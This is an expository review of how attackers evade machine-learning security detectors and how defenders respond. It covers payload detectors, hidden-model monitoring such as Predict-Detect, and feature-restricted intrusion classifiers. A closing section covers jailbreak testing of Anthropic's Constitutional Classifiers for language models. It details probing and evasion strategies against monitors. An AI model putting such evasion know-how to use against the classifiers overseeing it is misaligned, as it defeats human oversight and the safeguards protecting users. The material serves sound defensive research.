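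The Anagram paper considers an extreme case in which the attacker puts a single instruction in each packet and fills the rest with normal data. To catch this, Anagram would have to flag packets with almost any unfamiliar content, and the paper estimates that it would flag 10% to 25% of all packets. The paper proposes sending flagged packets to a second server, which handles requests normally while monitoring its own software for signs of an attack. The attacker cannot hide these signs by padding packets with normal data. A false positive then only slows down a legitimate request. If the second server is 20% slower, diverting 10% to 25% of traffic increases the average response time by 2% to 5%.

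### Secret parts of the packet

Wang and colleagues also tried to restore some of the attacker's uncertainty through randomised testing, which uses a secret random pattern to divide each packet into two parts. Anagram scores the parts separately and uses the higher score. The attacker can still learn what normal traffic looks like, but doesn't know where to place padding to dilute the malicious code in both parts.

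Suppose a packet has 1,000 sequences, of which 100 are unfamiliar, so it scores 10%. If the pattern divides the packet in half and 80 of the unfamiliar sequences fall into one half, that half scores 16%. Leaving aside sequences cut by the division, the packet's score is a weighted average of the scores of its two halves, so the higher-scoring half always scores at least as high as the whole packet. This is also true of normal packets, so splitting can increase false positives too.

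In ten trials for each sequence length, randomised testing still detected all the ordinary attacks in the test data. Its average false positive rate was similar to the standard version's, but the rate varied more from one random pattern to another, especially with short sequences. The trials didn't include an attacker who adapted to the method. Wang and colleagues report that a related method, which trains separate PAYL models on secret parts of the packet, stopped the blending attack but required substantial computation. They leave the details to a later report.

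Fogla and colleagues suggest a similar defence, in which PAYL would count pairs of bytes a secret distance apart instead of adjacent pairs. It could also combine several such models with different distances. They describe their early results as promising, but the overhead grows in proportion to the number of models.

Both defences depend on a secret about the detector that an attacker can't learn by watching normal traffic. Unlike the randomised ensemble in the 2018 experiments, a fixed pattern produces the same result every time, so repeating a probe reveals nothing new. An attacker who can see which packets get through might still work out the pattern by varying the probes, so the defender would then have to change it from time to time.

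All of these detectors need unencrypted payloads. Wang and Stolfo observed that encrypted traffic has an almost flat distribution of byte values, which leaves no pattern to profile or imitate. This is probably one reason newer network detectors often rely on packet size and timing instead.

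## Keeping features out of the deployed model

Anagram's secret pattern hides how the detector divides each packet. Sethi and colleagues propose hiding the importance of some features instead. The defender trains the deployed model on some of the informative features and saves the rest for a second, hidden model. The hidden model doesn't affect whether an input is accepted, so an attacker can't learn anything about the saved features by probing, however long they try.

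In the example with two binary features, the benign sample is (1,1) and the malicious sample is (0,0). Suppose the deployed model accepts inputs with X1 = 1, and the hidden model classifies inputs as benign if X2 = 1. An attacker who probes the deployed model learns that X1 must be 1 and that X2 makes no difference. If he then sends (1,0), the two models give different labels, which signals a possible attack. If he sends (1,1), both models label it benign, but he has copied the benign sample. If he picks X2 at random, the labels therefore differ half the time.

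The defender can use the hidden model only to raise an alarm, not to refuse inputs. Refusals would depend on X2, so the attacker could learn its benign value by probing. Accepting an input only when both models classify it as benign would be the same as using the strict rule. Unlike the unused features of an ordinary simple model, the hidden model is ready before the attack starts.

### Withholding half the features

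Sethi and colleagues tested this idea on their five datasets against the attacker who keeps only high-confidence probes. They removed a random half of the features before training the deployed ensemble, then measured how many of the attack samples would pass a model trained on the withheld half.

| Data | Training accuracy, all features | Training accuracy, half | AMD, all features | AMD, half | Attacks that pass the hidden model |
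|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 10 features | 100% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.17 | 67% |
| Mouse movements | 100% | 100% | 0.002 | 0.08 | 65% |
| Phishing | 93.1% | 89.4% | 0.19 | 0.56 | 47% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 97.1% | 95.1% | 0.22 | 0.65 | 32% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 0.16 | 0.52 | 32% |

Withholding features from the deployed model hardly changed how easy it was to evade. The share of attack samples it accepted (EAR) was about 0.99 with or without those features. Accuracy fell by less than five percentage points on every dataset, although on digits 1 and 7 this meant ten times as many errors. The share of successful attacks that divide an ensemble trained on all the features (AMD) rose by 0.28 on average.

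The last column is more useful than AMD, which is a poor measure of separability. On mouse movements, the hidden model rejected 35% of the attacks, but only about 8% of successful attacks made the classifiers in the AMD ensemble disagree. Each of those classifiers uses a random half of all the features, so it usually includes some that the attacker has matched, and the matched features can outweigh the rest. A model built only on withheld features avoids this problem.

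The difference affects how many inputs detection requires. If attacks again make up 5% of phishing traffic and 5% of benign inputs trigger the monitor, monitoring disagreement with the hidden model would take about 740 inputs to reach an increase of three standard errors. Monitoring the all-feature ensemble for divided votes took about 8,700.

However, much of this result follows from the set-up. The simulated attacker gets no feedback on the withheld features and changes every feature independently, so the values it gives the withheld ones are largely arbitrary. A linear boundary that divides the feature space roughly in half will accept about half of such values. The test doesn't cover attackers who can learn about the withheld features in another way.

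The hidden model could also be much stricter. Sethi and colleagues object to strict models because attackers can learn the benign data by probing them, but attackers can't probe a hidden model. If five binary features are withheld and an attacker sets them at random, the values will satisfy a majority rule half the time, but they will satisfy a rule that requires all five benign values only 1 time in 32. A one-class hidden model might therefore catch many of the attacks that the linear one missed. Its false positives would waste some of the defender's time but wouldn't block any users. Sethi and colleagues didn't test a one-class hidden model.

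### How Predict-Detect works

Sethi and Kantardzic turned the idea into Predict-Detect, a system for continuous traffic. It has a deployed prediction model and a hidden detection model.

The system first ranks the features by how well each separates benign from malicious training data. The ranking uses the F-value from analysis of variance, which compares the variation between the two classes with the variation within them. The system then assigns the odd-ranked features to one model and the even-ranked features to the other. A random division could put most of the informative features in one model. Some data have a natural division, as in a biometric system that checks both a face and a fingerprint.

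Both models receive complete inputs. During training, a constant replaces the features that a model shouldn't use, so the model learns to ignore them.

Next, the system measures how often the two models disagree under normal conditions. It trains them on nine-tenths of the training data, counts disagreements on the remaining tenth, and repeats this for each tenth. The results give a normal disagreement rate and its standard deviation. After deployment, the system updates a running average with every input:

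PD(t) = λ × PD(t − 1) + (1 − λ) × D(t)

Here D(t) is 1 if the models disagree on input t and 0 if they agree. The weight λ is (N − 1)/N, where N is a window size chosen by the defender. Without needing labels, the system tracks PD(t) and raises an alarm when it differs from the normal rate by more than θ standard deviations, with θ = 3 in most of the tests.

In an invented example, the models normally disagree on 2% of inputs, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so the alarm threshold is 5%. N is 500. Attacks suddenly make up half of the traffic, and the models disagree on 35% of the attacks. The running average climbs towards 18.5% and crosses the threshold after about 100 inputs. If attacks make up only 5% of traffic, the average settles at about 3.7%, and only random variation could trigger an alarm.

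The defender needs labels only after an alarm, when an expert labels the next N inputs. The system then compares the prediction model's accuracy on these inputs with its normal accuracy. If accuracy has fallen by more than θ standard deviations, the system retrains both models on the labelled inputs and calculates new normal rates. Otherwise it treats the alarm as false and keeps the old models. Because retraining uses only the new batch, the new models might miss older kinds of attack that the batch doesn't contain.

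### Results on simulated streams

Sethi and Kantardzic tested the system on streams of inputs built from four of the datasets. Each stream had 20,000 inputs, about half of them benign. The attacker began mixing probes into the malicious traffic after 1,000 inputs and launched the high-confidence attack after 10,000. A longer version repeated this cycle five times, with a new attack on the latest prediction model each time.

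They compared Predict-Detect with three other systems. The first never updated its model. The second received the correct label for every input immediately, which is unrealistic but gives an upper benchmark. The third was margin density drift detection, their earlier method of watching for divided votes. The table shows accuracy over the five-attack streams.

| Data | Never updated | Fully labelled | Margin density | Predict-Detect, same split | Predict-Detect, new split |
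|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 55.1% | 94.8% | 54.9% | 87.7% | 90.5% |
| Mouse movements | 54.8% | 97.6% | 54.9% | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Phishing | 50.7% | 95.7% | 62.4% | 93.1% | 94.7% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 52.9% | 95.0% | 73.0% | 91.5% | 93.5% |

"Same split" means the system kept the original division of features when it retrained, and "new split" means it ranked and divided them again. Margin density missed the attack in all four single-attack streams. In the longer streams, it signalled no attacks on two datasets and two of the five on the others. Predict-Detect detected the attacks in every stream. On average, it came within 3.6 percentage points of full labelling with the same split and within 1.9 points with the new split.

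It needed labels for an average of 6% of inputs with the same split and 5% with a new split, while the paper's abstract gives an overall average of under 6%. These percentages depend on how often attacks occur. In the longer streams, each alarm led to 1,000 labels, so five alarms in 100,000 inputs meant labeling 5% of them. With one attack in every two million inputs and no false alarms, only 0.05% would need labels.

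The comparison does not include labeling one input in a hundred at random. When attacks make up half of the traffic and nearly all of them get past the model, about half of its answers are wrong. Ten random labels from 1,000 inputs would then reveal about five errors, compared with one or none normally. These checks would require labels for 1% of the stream, and five batches of 1,000 labels for retraining would bring the total to 6%, about the same as Predict-Detect. The results on these streams therefore show that a hidden model can detect the attacks, but not that it needs fewer labels than random checks.

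Hidden models may be more useful when attacks are rare. In another test on the synthetic data, malicious inputs made up 5% of the stream, and the expert could label only 25 of the 500 inputs collected after an alarm. Choosing those 25 at random found about one malicious input, while taking up to half of them from inputs on which the models disagreed found about 12. The F-measure, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Sethi and Kantardzic had to halve θ to 1.5 for these streams. In the invented example, that would lower the alarm threshold to 3.5%, just below the 3.7% the running average reaches.

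The hidden model can work with fewer than half of the features. When Sethi and Kantardzic gave it only 10%, overall accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly, but false alarms appeared on the phishing and digit data. They recommend withholding 25% to 50% of the important features from the deployed model.

### After the first recovery

If the system keeps the same split when it retrains, the hidden features stay hidden. In the five-attack streams, keeping the split lowered accuracy by about two percentage points and added one or two false alarms on three of the four datasets.

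A new split can move hidden features into the deployed model, where an attacker can probe them. If the system divided the features at random each time, a given feature would have a 1 in 32 chance of staying hidden through five deployed models. An attacker who recorded the results from each model could learn something about nearly all the features. Sethi and Kantardzic recognise this risk and recommend keeping the old split while it remains accurate enough. They found no documented attack of this kind, and their simulated attacker starts afresh in each round.

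If an attacker has copied the benign values of every deployed feature, keeping the old split won't help. The defender must then start using the hidden features, which exposes them to probing. The defender can recover this way only while there are still hidden groups of features that can each support an accurate model. Sethi and Kantardzic divided the 499 features of a spam dataset into ten groups, which would allow at most nine recoveries. The weakest group gave 89% accuracy, compared with 96.2% for all the features together.

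### Disagreement without hidden features

A defender can also monitor disagreement within a deployed ensemble without hiding anything. In *When a Tree Falls*, Smutz and Stavrou (2016) tested this approach on PDFrate, a random forest that uses 202 features to detect malicious PDF files. They added a third answer, "uncertain", for files that between 25% and 75% of the trees classify as malicious. AMD uses the same range to define a divided vote.

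They tested it on attacks from two earlier studies, using 100 files per attack. Some attacks added decoy elements to malicious files to make them resemble benign ones. Others used reverse mimicry, which hides malicious content inside a benign file. The table gives results for a version of PDFrate trained on a public collection of 10,000 files.

| Attack | Files that pass a majority vote | Files that pass when "uncertain" ones are flagged |
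|---|---|---|
| Decoys, attacker knows the features only | 72 | 2 |
| Decoys, attacker also knows the classifier type | 85 | 7 |
| Decoys, attacker knows the training data as well | 95 | 33 |
| Script injected into a benign file | 97 | 30 |
| Executable embedded in a benign file | 99 | 77 |
| Malicious PDF embedded in a benign file | 100 | 93 |

Flagging uncertain files stopped most of the decoy attacks and affected few benign files. In a sample of about 100,000 files from a real network, this version flagged about 1.6% of the benign ones. A version trained on a larger, private collection flagged fewer than 0.5%, and none of the files with injected scripts or embedded executables got past it. Embedded PDFs still passed 81% of the time because they were inside compressed data that PDFrate didn't unpack, and checking for disagreement among classifiers can't detect an attack that leaves no trace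 in their features.

The ensemble's members must use different features for the method to work. Smutz and Stavrou built ensembles of 100 SVMs and tested them on two attacks designed to beat a single SVM. When each SVM used a random 10% of the features, the ensemble flagged 99% and 92% of the attack files. When each used 12.5%, it flagged only 5% and 1%. When every SVM used all the features but a different sample of the training data, it flagged none. Sethi and colleagues gave each classifier half of the features, which may be another reason so few attacks made their classifiers disagree.

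Uncertain files were also the most useful ones to label. Smutz and Stavrou retrained PDFrate after adding only 200 of 10,000 new files, the ones it had rated uncertain or malicious. The retrained detector was almost as accurate as one trained on all 10,000. This result comes from real files rather than synthetic data, and it supports the way Predict-Detect chooses inputs to label.

But these attacks predate the defence, so nobody had designed them to avoid the uncertain range. The high-confidence attacker in the 2018 experiments did avoid it, using only accept-or-refuse answers and an ensemble of his own. Li and Li (2020) also note in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* that ensembles can make attacks more effective. Smutz and Stavrou suggest that operators hide the exact vote share, since an attacker can use it to see whether his changes are working. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*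 (2017) presents an attack that improves a file step by step using only the final decision. A hidden model has an advantage against this attack because the attacker doesn't receive its decisions either.

### Redundant features

Hiding features works only if the data contain more information than the deployed model needs. Sethi and Kantardzic checked this on five security datasets by dividing the features in two and training a linear model on each half. On four datasets, the less accurate of these models was at most one percentage point below a model trained on all the features. On the fifth, phishing pages, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 92.1%, about doubling the errors. These figures don't separate false positives from missed attacks, so they don't show whether the loss would be acceptable to an operator who can refuse very few benign users.

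Redundancy can also help the attacker. If the same behaviour determines two features, an attacker who imitates that behaviour gets both right. A bot that replays recorded human mouse movements to match their speed will also match their curvature, even if the deployed model checks only speed. The simulated attacker couldn't benefit from this because the simulation set each feature separately.

The way Predict-Detect divides features could make this problem worse. Two nearly identical features have nearly identical F-values, so they are likely to be next to each other in the ranking. Assigning features alternately would then put one in the deployed model and the other in the hidden model. A defender who wants the hidden model to be independent should keep closely related features in the same model.

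### Kerckhoffs's principle

Sethi and colleagues raise the objection that their method relies on secrecy. Under Kerckhoffs's principle (1883), a system's security shouldn't depend on the attacker not knowing its design. They reply that the method doesn't directly violate this principle because the attacker knows all the features and is only misled about which ones matter. Sethi and Kantardzic defend Predict-Detect in the same way.

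This reply isn't convincing, because the defender is trying to keep secret which features matter. An attacker who has read about Predict-Detect can change one feature at a time and list those that never affect the deployed model's output. Some will be useless and others will belong to the hidden model, but he doesn't need to know which, because he can give all of them the most plausible benign values he can find.

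A better reply is that the attacker still has to find those values. They work somewhat like a cryptographic key, since knowing the design doesn't reveal them and a wrong guess gets no immediate response. But the defender can't replace them if they leak, as he could a key, because they depend on how benign users behave. The attacker may also get a delayed response by running two campaigns with different values for the suspected hidden features and seeing which one the defender blocks first.

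How well hiding features works therefore depends mainly on whether attackers can learn benign values without probing. An attacker who can watch normal traffic or collect a few benign files gets the values of hidden and deployed features together. Biggio and colleagues found that a small set of samples collected by the attacker can be enough to evade SVMs and neural networks with high probability. A reverse-mimicry file already has benign values for most features, including any hidden ones. Hiding features protects most when benign data are private, as with login habits.

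### The cost of letting attacks in

A defender who uses a hidden model must tolerate some successful attacks, because nearly all attacks pass the deployed model until it is retrained. In the longer streams, about 500 attack inputs arrived while the system collected 1,000 inputs for labelling, and others had arrived before the alarm. This may be acceptable for spam, but not for malware that can do serious harm if it gets through once.

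Withholding features also makes targeted attacks easier. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) describes a measure from earlier research called "hardness of evasion", which for binary features is the average minimum number of features an attacker must change. An attacker who starts from the all-zero sample must change six of ten features to win a majority vote, but only three if the deployed model uses just five of them. But if the attacker changes only those three, all five hidden features keep their malicious values and the hidden model will reject the input. Hidden models may therefore detect targeted attacks more reliably than the indiscriminate attacks that Sethi and colleagues simulated.

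The simulated expert supplied correct labels immediately on request, but real labels can take much longer. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020), a survey, cites research showing that antivirus labels may not settle until 20 or 30 days after a new threat appears. If 1,000 attacks arrived each day and the defender waited for those labels, 20,000 to 30,000 attacks would reach the deployed model before retraining. Analysts could label a small batch by hand much sooner, which makes it more important to choose the right inputs to label.

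Ceschin and colleagues also warn that attackers can poison drift detectors that update themselves on unverified samples. Predict-Detect reduces this risk by requiring expert labels before it retrains. But even an attacker who doesn't know the hidden features can trigger alarms by sending many inputs with random values for every feature that doesn't affect the answer. If the deployed model classifies these inputs correctly, each alarm uses up a batch of labels without any retraining.

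## Recent traffic classifiers with fewer features

Predict-Detect leaves some features out of the deployed model and reserves them for detection. Several studies from 2024 to 2026 examine leaving features out of network classifiers entirely and report that this can make evasion harder, whereas in the 2018 account simple models were easier to evade.

A "feature-restricted" classifier is simple in the sense used here, not restrictive, because its designers have removed features.

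Most of the classifiers in these studies label flows. A flow is one exchange of packets between two machines. The classifier's inputs are measurements of the flow, such as its duration and the number of bytes sent each way, rather than the packets' contents.

### A shallow network with 30 features

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), a draft paper from May, makes the strongest case for simple models. It compares about 2,200 versions of a neural network that detects intrusions. The data come from a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public benchmark that mixes benign traffic with attacks such as password guessing and denial of service. elShehaby and Matrawy ranked 123 features by F-value, the statistic that Predict-Detect also uses, then trained networks with one to five hidden layers on sets of 12 to 123 features.

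Their attacker knows everything about the network and can change its input features directly. The simplest of the three attacks turns a flow x into

x + ε × sign(∇J)

where ∇J is the gradient of the network's error. Every feature moves by ε in whichever direction increases the error. The other two attacks take several smaller steps within the same limit. The numerical features have a standard deviation of 1, so ε = 0.5 lets the attacker move each of them by half a standard deviation.

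A linear classifier shows why extra features can help this attacker. If it adds up the features with weights wᵢ, the attack can change the total by up to

ε × Σ |wᵢ|

Suppose 30 strong features have weights of 0.1 and 93 weak ones have weights of 0.03. With ε = 0.5, an attacker can shift the total by 1.5 by changing only the strong features and by 2.9 by changing all 123. The weak features nearly double the possible shift, even if they add little to detection.

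The experiments mostly fit this explanation. Attacks succeeded more often as the number of features rose from 30 to 123 and as the networks got deeper. However, networks with 12 features were easier to evade than those with 30 when ε was 0.1 or 0.3. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that when a network has so few features, any change affects an important one. The 12-feature networks were also worse detectors before any attack. With one hidden layer, the 12-feature network missed 5.4% of malicious flows, compared with 0.09% for 30 features and 0.02% for all 123.

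The paper recommends one hidden layer, about 30 features and the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input. At ε = 0.5, attacks on this network succeeded less than 30% of the time. The success rates exceeded 50% and 60% against two deeper ReLU networks that used all the features and had adversarial training (training on simulated attacks). Deep networks with other activation functions failed almost completely, despite the same training.

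This comparison changes the depth, the number of features and the training method at once, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from having fewer features, or whether adversarial training would also help the small network.

The attacks may also have failed even though inputs that evade the network exist. All three attacks follow the gradient, and elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, in which flat parts of the function give the attack no direction to follow. Flat scores also made neural networks look robust in the PDF experiments.

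### Features that an attacker can change

A ranking by F-value takes no account of who controls each feature. An earlier paper, *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2024), scores features by how far an attacker can change them in real traffic. The score is the geometric mean of five numbers (the fifth root of their product):

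- 0 if changing the feature would break the connection or the attack, as with a destination address, and 1 otherwise
- a number that rises from 0.5 for a feature with two possible values to 1 for a feature with at least 255
- 0.5 + 0.5/2^c for a feature that is strongly correlated with c others, since changing it changes them too
- 0 for a feature beyond the attacker's reach, such as many measurements of the server's replies, 0.5 if he can influence it only through several of his own features, and 1 otherwise
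- 0.5 if he would have to alter packets throughout the flow, as with an average, and 1 otherwise

If any of the numbers is zero, the whole score is zero. For example, if the longest gap between the packets that the attacker sends is strongly correlated with three other features, its third number is 0.5625 and the rest are 1, so it scores 0.89. With the same correlations, the average length of those packets scores 0.78 because its fifth number is 0.5 instead of 1. The paper counts scores of 0.87 or more as high, scores of 0 as low, and those in between as medium. Of the 88 original features in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 31 score high, 19 medium and 38 low.

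elShehaby and Matrawy trained four kinds of classifier on the low-scoring features alone, using this benchmark and an older one. The F-measure never fell by more than 0.003. They then tested a padding attack by other researchers on recordings of real malware traffic. This attacker adds random bytes to packets without seeing or querying the classifier. Before the change, he evaded a support vector machine with up to 39% of his attempts and one type of neural network with up to 38%. Afterwards he never succeeded. In a separate test, a stronger attack that changed features within realistic limits fell from 60% success to zero, while adversarial training reduced it to 4%.

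The zeros are almost guaranteed, because padding can't affect a classifier if none of its features depends on padding. The tests suggest that the score identified the features these attacks change, but they provide little evidence about an attacker who can change other features.

Removing features also works best when the defender retrains the classifier. elShehaby and Matrawy took classifiers that had already learned to rely on the manipulable features and replaced those features with typical values. On the malware recordings, the support vector machine's detection rate fell from 99.7% to 30.6%. Recalibration recovered much of the loss, whereas a classifier retrained on the low-scoring features showed no drop in detection.

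Which features are stable depends on the attacker. Someone attacking a company's server can't easily change the size of its replies, but a botnet operator may control both the infected computer and the server that sends it commands, so he can change traffic in both directions. Changing one feature can also change others. In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can directly set three of 13 features used to monitor internet-connected devices: the flow's duration, the packets he sends and the bytes he sends. Five more, all totals or rates, change as a result. For example, the rate at which packets come back falls if he prolongs the connection.

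The loss of accuracy was small but may be greater on harder data. In the 2024 tests, the classifiers that elShehaby and Matrawy trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 all had F-measures above 0.99, even with only the low-scoring features, so the benchmark contains much more information than a classifier needs. They also derived some of the low-scoring features from network addresses and port numbers. Other researchers have warned that a classifier trained on addresses can learn to recognise particular address ranges instead of attack behaviour. elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge this warning and reply that they used only the geographic region.

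### Watching for longer or removing features

*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) found a much larger disadvantage to removing features. It studied classifiers that identify the application behind an encrypted connection using only the size, direction and timing of its first 30 packets. The defender is a censor who blocks some applications and allows others, and the evader disguises blocked traffic as traffic from one chosen allowed application. The evader can change packet sizes and timing within limits, but not directions.

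Wu and colleagues tested two changes to the classifier on a dataset with five classes of traffic. The first change increased the number of packets the classifier examined, while the evader still altered only the first 30. The second removed features that the evader could change.

| What the classifier sees | F-measure on unaltered traffic | Disguised flows taken for the chosen application | Disguised flows not recognised as their true class |
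|---|---|---|---|
| 30 packets, all features | 97.2% | 82.4% | 90.2% |
| 50 packets, all features | 98.8% | 43.6% | 68.7% |
| 100 packets, all features | 97.7% | 26.1% | 46.4% |
| Direction and timing only | 62.1% | 42.3% | 56.4% |
| Direction only | 41.5% | 2.7% | 7.4% |

Examining 50 packets cut evasion about as much as removing packet size did, without making the classifier less accurate on unaltered traffic. However, the classifier must track each connection for longer and classifies it later. The delay may not matter to someone measuring traffic, but a harmful connection might do its damage within 100 packets. The benefit also depends on the evader not altering the later packets, and Wu and colleagues didn't test an evader who altered all 100.

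The direction-only classifier almost eliminated evasion, but it was too inaccurate to be useful. Since the evader can't change directions, the remaining 2.7% probably consists of the classifier's ordinary mistakes. Accuracy fell much more than in the 2024 experiments, partly because those classifiers kept dozens of features that attackers could hardly change, while this one kept only a sequence of directions and had to tell five kinds of traffic apart.

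These evasion rates are close to a worst case for the defender, because the evader sees all 30 packets before altering the first. When the evader had to decide packet by packet, an average of 33.2% of flows passed as the chosen application on the same dataset, and 5.6% did on a dataset of mobile traffic. Wu and colleagues didn't repeat the defence experiments under this condition.

### Why fewer features can make evasion harder

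The attacks in these studies are targeted, so evasion is possible only if the classifier accepts an input within reach of the original malicious flow. How much it accepts elsewhere doesn't matter. The 2018 attack, by contrast, was indiscriminate, and simple models were easy to evade because they accepted so much of the feature space.

Suppose flows have two features, the size of the packets the attacker sends and the size of the server's replies, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker can change only the first. Benign flows lie between 0.6 and 0.9 on both features, and malicious flows between 0.1 and 0.4. Four rules separate them perfectly before anyone tries to evade. The table shows how each rule performs on random points and on a malicious flow with the value 0.3 on both features.

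| Rule | Accepts a flow if | Random points accepted | Increase in sent size needed to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | sent size + reply size > 1 | 50% | more than 0.4 |
| Reply only | reply size > 0.5 | 50% | evasion impossible |
| Sent only | sent size > 0.5 | 50% | more than 0.2 |
| Both required | sent size > 0.5 and reply size > 0.5 | 25% | evasion impossible |

If the defender drops sent size from the sum rule, this flow can no longer get through. Dropping reply size instead halves the change the attacker needs. An attacker who can raise sent size by at most 0.3 fails against the sum rule but beats the rule that checks only sent size. However, an attacker who submits random points gets past all three rules equally often. The number of features therefore matters less to a targeted attacker than which features the defender keeps.

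The fourth rule is the strictest. It blocks the flow as reliably as the reply-only rule and accepts half as many random points. Dropping sent size from this rule wouldn't help against the targeted attack and would double the random attacker's chances. Removing a manipulable feature helps only if the classifier lets a good value on that feature make up for a bad value on another. Linear models and neural networks often allow this, but a rule that checks each feature separately doesn't.

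These studies compare classifiers with fewer features to looser classifiers with more features. None tests a one-class model that encloses benign traffic, so they don't show that simple models are safer than restrictive ones. A one-class model might resist the same attacks without losing any features, although it would probably refuse more benign users.

### Separability after evasion

In the two-feature example, a malicious flow that evades the sum rule still has a reply size of 0.3, which no benign flow has, so the defender can repair the classifier by checking reply size. The only malicious flows that evade the reply-only rule are those whose replies look benign. If the attacker also gives such a flow a benign sent size, the defender may be unable to separate it from benign traffic using these two features.

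Removing manipulable features can therefore block the reparable evasions but leave the irreparable ones possible, as the strict rule for ten binary features can. The removed features would also work poorly in a hidden model, because an attacker who learns their benign values can copy them.

None of the four studies directly measured separability after successful evasion. In the 2024 tests, the classifiers with only low-scoring features had no successful evasions to examine. The 2026 draft reports how much confidence the networks lost under attack. The loss was large for shallow networks and small for deep ones, which elShehaby and Matrawy interpret as a sign that deep networks make confident mistakes. If so, a monitor that flags uncertain decisions would miss many attacks on them. But the paper defines the loss as the fall in the probability of the correct class, which would be large for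 a confident mistake. The interpretation works only if they actually measured confidence in whichever class the network chose.

Debicha and colleagues came closer to a direct test. Their attacker has a copy of the detector, trained on similar data, and moves malicious flows towards the average benign flow until the copy classifies them as benign. The defender then trains a filter on altered flows and places it in front of the real detector. The filter combines the outputs of 13 small classifiers, one for each feature.

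| Detector | Altered flows detected without the filter | Altered flows detected with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 49% | 68% |
| Random forest | 53% | 70% |
| Decision tree | 52% | 63% |
| XGBoost | 64% | 74% |

These figures are averages over four versions of the attacker's copy, using the better of two ways of combining the answers. If the filter only adds detections, it caught between about a quarter and just over a third of the flows that had evaded each detector. This assumption is doubtful because one detection rate fell from 50% to 39% with the other way of combining the answers.

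Most of the evading flows got through a defence trained to recognise them, as one would expect if they were hard to separate from ordinary traffic. But a better detector might exist, because a filter that judges each feature separately can miss odd combinations, such as too few packets for a normal duration. However, a single classifier trained on altered flows did about as well as the filter for three of the four detectors. Debicha and colleagues report no false positive rates for the filter, so its detection rates don't set a lower limit on the total variation distance.

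The NetGuise experiments with longer observation windows allow a rough estimate of how much successful evasions differ from genuine traffic. Of every 1,000 disguised flows, 824 passed as the chosen application when the classifier used 30 packets, and 261 when it used 100. If both tests used the same flows, at least 563 of the 824 successful evasions, or 68%, failed against the longer window. The 100-packet classifier had an average F-measure of 97.7% over five classes, so it misclassified at most 21% of the genuine flows of any one application. Over 100 packets, the total variation distance between the evasions that succeeded at 30 packets and the traffic they imitated was therefore at least about 0.47 (68% minus 21%), and probably higher.

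The evader hadn't changed the later packets, so they acted like features in a hidden model. Within the first 30 packets, separability is less clear. Wu and colleagues plotted the distributions of packet size and timing after the disguise. When the imitated application used larger packets, the disguised packet sizes largely overlapped with the genuine ones. When the disguise depended mainly on timing, traces of the original application remained. These plots show one feature at a time, so flows that overlap in both size and timing could still differ in how the two vary together.

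Wu and colleagues also retrained the classifier four times on disguised flows. The share of flows that passed as the chosen application fell from 82.4% to 43.5%, but the evader also retrained in every round, so the result reflects both the defender's recovery and the evader's response. They warn that a tighter boundary around disguised traffic could block more legitimate users, but they did not measure how many. They could have measured separability by taking the evader that had beaten the previous classifier, testing each retrained classifier on new flows from it, and counting how many genuine flows the retrained classifier blocked.

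## Safety classifiers for language models

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, also use classifiers to stop attacks. These safety classifiers screen requests and answers for dangerous content, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. The benign traffic consists of ordinary user requests. Attacks are targeted because the attacker wants a correct, detailed answer to a particular harmful question. Attackers often use jailbreaks, which are ways of writing prompts to get past the safeguards.

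Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which tested its own systems. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first versions of these systems, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes their successors. Comparable figures from other developers appear scarce.

### Training and thresholds

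Sharma and colleagues begin with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and prohibited content. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of school chemistry and prohibits instructions for producing certain toxic chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. The researchers expand this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and applying known jailbreak techniques to them. They then add harmless conversations and train an existing language model to distinguish prohibited content from permitted content.

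The result is a two-class classifier that is neither restrictive nor simple in the senses used here, since it doesn't enclose benign requests and it uses the whole text. An input classifier scores each request before the model answers. An output classifier updates its score after each word or part of a word, predicting whether the full answer will be harmful. When a score exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the request or cuts off the answer. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier stricter by shrinking its acceptance region.

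For their chemical-weapons classifiers, Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false refusals. Under one limit, the system could refuse at most 0.5% more of the longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, than it would without classifiers.

### Stricter and looser versions

The prototype was so strict that it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. About 183 outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, one that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. None of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

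An improved version with the same purpose refused far less often. Sharma and colleagues also built a version that covers only chemical weapons and tested it on automated jailbreaks using techniques absent from its training data.

| Version | Attacks used in the test | Success without classifiers | Success with classifiers | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Sample of the testers' prompts | 14% | 0.5% | About 44% |
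| Improved version | Same sample | 14% | Below 0.5% | About 1.74% |
| Chemical weapons only | Automated jailbreaks | 86% | 4.4% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

The improved version refused about one twenty-fifth as much ordinary traffic as the prototype and still blocked more of the sampled prompts. However, the testers had written those prompts to evade the prototype, and they might have succeeded more often against the improved version if they had targeted it. The 0.38-point increase in the refusal rate amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic describes the increase as not statistically significant.

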